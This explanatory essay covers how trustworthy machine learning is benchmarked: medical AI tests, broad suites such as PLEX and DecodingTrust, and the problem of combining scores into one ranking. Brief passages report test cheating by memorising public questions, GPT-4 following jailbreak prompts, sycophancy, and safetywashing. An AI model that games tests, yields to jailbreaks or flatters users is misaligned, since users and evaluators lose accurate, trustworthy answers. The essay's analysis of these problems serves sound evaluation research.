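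A language model may have read any public question during training, so a rule against tuning on the test is not enough, and the questions must be kept secret. Wu and colleagues published 30% of their cases and kept the rest private. To see how cheating would affect scores, they made two models memorise the public cases. Both then scored almost perfectly on those cases but not on the private ones, and none of the systems under test showed such a gap. This check could not detect whether a company had saved private questions from an earlier run. The head of OpenEvidence, one of the companies tested, made a related complaint to Fortune about retests after its rival Doximity came first. The ranking matters less than the dispute suggests, since Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in severe errors among the four clinical tools.

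Whether a baseline is fair now depends on the prompt, much as it depended on training length for the UCI tables. In NOHARM, instructions to give a complete answer improved the general models' results but worsened those of the clinical tools, so a benchmark with only one prompt would favour one group over the other. Cost is less of an obstacle than it was for RETINA. Running MedHELM on one model in 2025 cost about $800 to $1,800. Grading can account for most of that. For GPT-4o mini, generating the answers cost $39 and the jury's grading cost $766.

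The design goal that most needs adapting for language models is scoring uncertainty in a way that matches the doctor's decision. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* lists explaining uncertainty without overstating confidence as a quality to measure, and a HealthBench rubric can award points for a suitable hedge. But the total score does not show whether a model hedges more on the answers it gets wrong, which a doctor needs to know when deciding what to check. A benchmark could ask the model to attach a confidence to each recommendation, pass the least certain ones to a doctor and score the harm left in the rest. This would be a referral curve for the parts of a plan. It would work for bad recommendations but not for omissions, which make up most of the severe errors in NOHARM, because a model cannot attach a low confidence to advice it never gave.

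## Can one benchmark measure trustworthy machine learning in general?

Each test described so far concerns a particular use, such as eye screening or medical advice. Developers, buyers and regulators would often prefer a test of whether a model is trustworthy in general. That hope rests on three claims, which need separate evidence:

- One well-chosen task can stand for all other tasks.
- One suite of tasks can cover every quality that people mean by "trustworthy".
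- One number can sum up a model's results on the whole suite.

### The case for a broad suite

*PLEX* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022) attempts a general test of reliability, using ten types of task. It defines reliability as a model's ability to work consistently across real-world settings, and divides it into uncertainty, robust generalization and adaptation. A reliable model should do well in all three areas with its ordinary output, without a special score designed for each task, though developers still train it further on each dataset.

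| Area | Type of task | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Calibration | Whether stated probabilities match how often the model is right |
| Uncertainty | Selective prediction | Performance when a person takes the least certain cases |
| Uncertainty | Open set recognition | Whether the model notices classes absent from training |
| Uncertainty | Label uncertainty | Whether its probabilities match the split among human labellers |
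| Generalization | In-domain | Performance on data like the training data |
| Generalization | Covariate shift | The same classes in a new form, such as drawings of dogs instead of photographs |
| Generalization | Subpopulation shift | Performance on one part of the data, such as terriers among dogs |
| Adaptation | Active learning | Whether the model can choose which examples people should label next |
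| Adaptation | Few-shot learning | Accuracy after 1 to 25 examples of each class |
| Adaptation | Few-shot uncertainty | Calibration and open set recognition after a few examples |

These tasks use 40 datasets, 14 for training and 26 for testing under shift. RETINA is one of the sources. To compare models, Tran and colleagues put all the metrics on a common scale and average them, 139 for images and 54 for text.

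They also built models, called Plex, to do well on the suite. These start from large pretrained networks and add a form of ensemble that needs little extra computation and a last layer that represents uncertainty better. Plex set new records on many of the 40 datasets. The previous record holders were usually models specialised for one problem, according to Tran and Lakshminarayanan (2022) in *Towards Reliability in Deep Learning Systems*. On everyday photographs, Plex had roughly half the calibration error of the same network without the additions.

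The results also suggest that different aspects of reliability might largely reflect a single property. A network's average score on the image tasks had a correlation of −0.98 with its loss on the pretraining images, so networks with lower loss were almost always more reliable. The correlation was about as strong for generalization and adaptation separately, but weaker for uncertainty (−0.76). If scores on so many tests rise and fall together, a developer could learn a lot from running only a few.

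A common suite has practical advantages too. Tran and colleagues complain that researchers have developed separate techniques for each task, and that methods for recognising unfamiliar classes often do worse at other things. When everyone reports results on the same suite, readers can see where a method does worse. The approach is modelled on GLUE, a set of language tasks that encouraged researchers to look for general-purpose methods.

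Researchers have built similar suites for language models. DecodingTrust (2023) covers eight areas, including toxic language, privacy, fairness and resistance to hostile inputs. TrustLLM (2024) compares 16 models in six areas, and its successor, TrustGen (2025), generates new test cases instead of using a fixed set. A broad suite can reveal conflicts between qualities. DecodingTrust found that GPT-4 was usually more trustworthy than GPT-3.5 on standard tests, but easier to mislead with prompts written to defeat its safeguards, because it followed the misleading instructions more closely.

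AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, need further measures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, from 2026, divides their reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Consistency needs its own score because average success does not measure it. Suppose two agents each complete 90 of 100 tasks per run, but one always fails the same ten and the other fails ten at random each time. The first agent will complete 90 of the tasks in all five of five runs, while the second will do so for only about 59. Users can learn which tasks not to give the first agent.

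### Can one task stand for all the others?

Band and colleagues wrote that no set of benchmark tasks is a panacea, and they did not claim that RETINA measures trustworthy machine learning in general. Their results support this view, since the best method for American photographs was not the best for Indian ones.

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested 19 uncertainty methods on 13 tasks, using ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and CIFAR-10, a set of small images. They started all the ImageNet methods from the same pretrained network, tuned each one, and ran it with five random seeds. Different methods did best on different tasks.

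| Task on ImageNet | Best methods | Their weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising distorted photographs | Mahalanobis, which measures how far a photograph's features lie from those of the training set | Could not separate right from wrong answers on ordinary photographs |
| Separating right from wrong answers | Evidential methods, which train a network to output a distribution over class probabilities | Lower accuracy |
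| Stating accurate probabilities | Temperature scaling, and the Laplace method, which fits a bell curve around the trained weights | No better than a plain network at separating right from wrong answers |

The evidential methods show why different methods can do best on two tasks that sound alike. Suppose one model makes 200 errors on 1,000 photographs and another makes 100. A specialist checks the 200 photographs each model is least certain about, and finds 140 of the first model's errors and 60 of the second's. The first model is better at flagging its mistakes, since the specialist caught 70% of them, compared with 60% of the second's. But it leaves 60 errors among the other 800 photographs, and the second model leaves 40. Mucsányi and colleagues conclude that designing a system to detect errors is a different goal from designing one to reduce them.

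The Mahalanobis result is less impressive than it looks, because Mahalanobis was the only method trained on distorted photographs of the same kind and strength as those in the test. Its advantage disappeared when the distortion was one step stronger.

Changing the dataset also changed the ranking of methods. On nine of the 13 tasks, the rankings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had a correlation of 0.5 or less. Even the broad conclusion about distribution shift differed. As the researchers distorted the CIFAR-10 pictures more heavily, the methods became less accurate and worse at detecting errors. On ImageNet, accuracy fell below 25% while error detection hardly changed.

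For referral on ordinary ImageNet photographs, the choice of method made little difference. Most methods came within 1.4 points of AUC of a plain network at picking out errors, and most had nearly the same average accuracy over all referral rates. A developer who only needed referral on such photographs could use almost any of them, but could not have learned this from the retinal tests, where the gaps between methods were much larger.

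Plex's correlation of −0.98 is stronger evidence, because it suggests that a network that does well on most tasks will do well on the next one. RETINA offers a way to check this. On its American photographs, the best ensemble of older and much smaller networks had an AUC of 92.5%, compared with 88.9% for a large Plex model and 89.8% for the same pretrained network without Plex's additions. Tran and colleagues suggest that pretraining didn't help because photographs of retinas look too different from the web images it used.

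Plex also had the confidence problem that RETINA had found in other models. As Plex referred more Indian patients to the specialist, its accuracy on the rest rose and then fell, because too many of its most confident predictions were wrong. A simpler variant that changed only the last layer matched or beat Plex in all four retinal referral tests. So the model with the best average over 139 metrics was not the best choice for the only medical task in the suite with a referral test. Safety-critical tasks are often unusual, and a correlation calculated over many tasks can be almost perfect but still be a poor guide to an unusual one.

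### Can one suite cover everything people mean by "trustworthy"?

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji and colleagues argue that no finite dataset can stand for general ability, even one that combines many tasks. People choose every dataset at a particular time for a particular purpose. They can keep adding datasets to a collection, but they have no complete list of situations to check it against for what is missing.

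Statisticians can draw conclusions about a population from a finite sample when they have a list from which to choose at random. A clinic, for example, can list its diabetic patients, choose 1,000 at random and estimate how a program would do on the rest. Nobody has a list of all the situations in which a model ought to be trustworthy. Benchmark builders rarely sample at random even for narrower purposes. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), for which 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks, found that only 17.1% used any random sampling and about 39% took at least some of their questions from whatever data were easy to get.

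Reusing convenient questions can distort what a benchmark measures. Some benchmarks reuse problems from a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model could do well on these problems and still fail when the numbers are large.

Whether one benchmark can measure trustworthy machine learning in general is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. Two of their checks suit a set of benchmarks. A test's scores should agree with scores on other tests of the same quality (convergent validity), but not closely with scores on tests of different qualities (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both checks to 56 AI benchmarks.

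The usual estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty do badly on the second check. Mucsányi and colleagues calculated both for twelve methods on ImageNet, using the standard decomposition, and found a rank correlation of at least 0.78 for every method. A photograph with a high value for one nearly always had a high value for the other. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous photographs are also rarer in the training set, but they estimate that this accounts for at most 0.45. A suite that reported the two estimates as separate qualities would largely measure the same thing twice.

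In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides general ability. They scored 26 chat models on general ability, using the single combination of twelve standard tests on which the models differed most. This combination captured about 71% of the variation in the twelve tests. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking by ability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark, where a higher score always meant a safer model.

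| Benchmark | What a high score should mean | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups of people alike | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts that try to defeat safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −67% |
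| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general ability. Ren and colleagues warn that a company could train a larger model, see these scores rise and present the result as progress on safety, a practice they call safetywashing.

Even two measures of calibration can differ in how strongly they correlate with accuracy. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a 20.1% correlation. For image models, the correlations were 98.5% and 15.2%. The Brier score reflects more than calibration, so anyone who used it to pick the better-calibrated of two models could choose the wrong one.

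A benchmark that correlates highly with ability can still be useful. A more capable model may really make fewer false claims, which benefits its users whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues accept that capable systems cause fewer accidents of some kinds. Their evidence shows that such a benchmark adds little to a suite that already measures ability, but not that it fails to measure truthfulness. The correlations also describe models from 2024 or earlier and could be different for current ones.

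By the same reasoning, Plex's average score largely measures how well a network fits its pretraining data. Tran and colleagues see the correlation as good news because it means that better pretraining improves reliability. It also means that most of the 139 metrics add little information beyond the pretraining loss. The two calibration metrics were the main exceptions, consistent with the low correlation that Ren and colleagues found for calibration error.

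A more basic problem with claiming full coverage is that people disagree about what belongs in the suite. Plex includes the ability to learn from a few examples but not privacy, while DecodingTrust includes privacy but does not test how efficiently a model learns from new data. Neither choice is wrong, because the meaning of "trustworthy" doesn't determine which qualities to include. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 78.2% of the benchmarks defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. A critic can check whether a suite measures each quality on a stated list, but nobody could check a claim that it covers every quality of trustworthiness.

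### Can one number sum up the results?

Even if everyone agreed on a list of tasks, a benchmark would still need a rule for combining the results. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare a multi-task benchmark to an election in which the models are candidates and the tasks are voters. Here is such an election with three models and three tasks.

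| Task | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye screening | A | B | C |
| Street scenes | B | C | A |
| Medical advice | C | A | B |

Model A beats model B on eye screening and medical advice, B beats model C on eye screening and street scenes, and C beats A on street scenes and medical advice. Whichever model the benchmark ranks first, another model beats it on two of the three tasks.

Such circles also occur with real models. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) compared models on formal logic questions by treating accuracy, running time and output length as three votes. GPT-4 was more accurate than Qwen1.5 and gave shorter output, Qwen1.5 was more accurate and faster than GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was faster than GPT-4 and gave shorter output.

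The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that this problem has no perfect solution. Applied to benchmarks, his theorem concerns rules that turn the tasks' rankings of three or more models into one overall ranking. No such rule can handle every possible set of rankings and also meet these three conditions:

- No single task always decides the result.
- If every task ranks one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
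- The overall order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two against each other.

HELM, a large benchmark suite for language models, ranks each model by how often it beats another model on a task. This rule violates the last condition, as an example from Zhang and Hardt shows. The example ranks three models on nine tasks and then adds a fourth model, D.

| Number of tasks | Order before D joins | Order after D joins |
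|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

At first A and B have 10 wins each and C has 7. After D is added, B has 19 wins and A has 16, so B leads, even though A and B rank in the same order on every task as before. (Zhang and Hardt's printed figure for A corresponds to 17 wins, but their rankings give 16.) Zhang and Hardt then looked for the additions that would most change the rankings in eleven real benchmarks of this kind. In more than half of them, adding weaker models could move one of the top models by at least half the length of the list of top models.

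Most benchmarks avoid Arrow's theorem by averaging scores, which also accounts for the size of the differences. But an average depends on the scale of each task. Suppose model X scores 90% on one yes-or-no task and 60% on another, and model Y scores 70% and 75%. X leads with an average of 75% against 72.5%. Now someone replaces half the labels in the first task with coin tosses. Each model gets about half of those right, so X's score falls to 70% and Y's to 60%. X is still ahead on the first task and Y on the second, but Y now has the higher average, 67.5% against 65%.

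Zhang and Hardt searched for the label noise that would most change the model rankings on seven benchmarks that use averages. The test was severe because the noise could leave as little as 1% of a task's labels intact. Even when at least 10% stayed intact, the most affected model moved between 18% and 71% of the length of the list, depending on the benchmark. Noise could change the overall ranking more in suites whose tasks disagreed more about which models were best (correlation 0.96). Broader coverage therefore makes a suite's overall ranking less stable, and the most stable suite would be one that repeated a single task.

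An average can also hide a loss on one measure. Suppose a new model rises from 60 to 80 on moral knowledge and falls from 70 to 55 on resisting flattery. Its average rises from 65 to 67.5, although it now tells users what they want to hear more often. The problem grows with the number of metrics. If all 139 of Plex's image metrics count equally, a model that dropped from a perfect score to zero on one of them would lose only 0.7 points out of 100 overall.

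A single total score gives developers a reason to train for whichever tasks raise it with the least effort. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) turns this into a mathematical problem by assigning each task a training cost.

Other ways of combining the results do not remove the difficulty. In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) argue that average scores may create an illusion of progress, and propose rules from voting theory instead. But in the circle of A, B and C, each model comes first, second and third exactly once, so a rule can choose a winner only by giving some task more weight or by favouring a model.

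Gordienko and colleagues offer the best defence of overall rankings. Arrow's theorem assumes that a rule must handle every possible set of rankings, but real measures tend to follow patterns. For example, suppose each measure ranks one model size highest and ranks other models lower the further they are from that size. With an odd number of measures, majority voting then never produces a circle. The researchers checked 198,702 combinations of models, measures and exam subjects, and majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 93.7% of them, compared with 66.6% for random rankings.

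The result depends heavily on what the measures have in common:

| Three measures used | Consistent rankings |
|---|---|
| Three of accuracy | 100% |
| Two of accuracy, one of efficiency | 99.9% |
| One of accuracy, two of efficiency | 80.8% |

The measures of accuracy differ mainly in how strictly an answer must match the expected text, so they nearly always agree, and a user could need only one. With more varied measures, about one combination in five produced a circle. Most of the tests compared only three to five models, and the patterns that prevent circles became rarer as the number of models grew. Overall rankings are therefore possible more often than Arrow's theorem might suggest, but they are least dependable for the varied suites that a general test of trustworthiness would need.

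When no consistent ranking exists, Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking whether one model beats every other. If none does, they report a shortlist, which is the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. On 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection, majority voting gave a full ranking for 40, a clear winner for another 21, and a shortlist for 18 of the remaining 19.

A total makes sense when its parts share a unit, such as the expected harm from missed cases and unnecessary referrals. But each clinic has to set its own penalties for these errors, so two clinics' totals might rank the same models differently.

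### A profile of scores for each use

Of the three claims, only the one about suites holds, and only in a weaker form. A suite can usefully measure several named qualities for a stated set of uses if it reports a separate score for each quality instead of a total.

The retinal benchmark by Jebeli and colleagues shows results that a total score would hide. The table gives results for their general-purpose network before and after test-time augmentation, with AURC as the referral score.

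| Disease | AUC (higher is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) | AURC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma | 90.8% → 92.2% | 0.171 → 0.059 | 0.078 → 0.042 |
| Macular degeneration | 91.1% → 90.3% | 0.257 → 0.183 | 0.126 → 0.052 |
| Retinopathy | 79.2% → 80.6% | 0.045 → 0.063 | 0.167 → 0.184 |

For glaucoma, augmentation improved all three scores. For retinopathy, it made the network better at ranking diseased eyes above healthy ones, but worsened its probabilities and its choice of cases to refer. A researcher who looked only at AUC would recommend augmentation for retinopathy and advise against it for macular degeneration, while one who looked only at AURC would do the opposite. Averaging the scores would not resolve this conflict, because they measure different things.

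With a profile, a user can set a minimum for each quality, so that a strength in one cannot make up for a dangerous weakness in another. Suppose a clinic tells patients their probability of disease and will accept a calibration error of at most 0.10. With augmentation, the network meets that limit for glaucoma but not for macular degeneration, even though its AURC for macular degeneration fell by more than half. A clinic that used the scores only to decide which patients see a specialist first could ignore calibration error.

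A profile also shows where a model needs work, which is why Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts of a complex quality separately. They accept that combining several measures of the same quality can help when no single one is adequate. Averaging four imperfect calibration tests may give a better estimate of calibration, but if a privacy score is added, the average no longer estimates either quality.

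Profiles have drawbacks. They produce no overall winner, and a company can advertise the one row in which its product comes first. A buyer can guard against this by choosing the rows and the minimums before seeing any results. Adding rows also makes a misleading result more likely. If each of ten independent rows has a 5% chance of failing a sound model by chance, the model has about a 40% chance of failing at least one. A profile therefore needs a margin of error for every score, but only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

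Users don't always have to weigh one quality against another. A clinic can drop a model if another is at least as good on every measure that matters and better on at least one. It then has to set priorities only among the remaining models, which it can test on its own patients.
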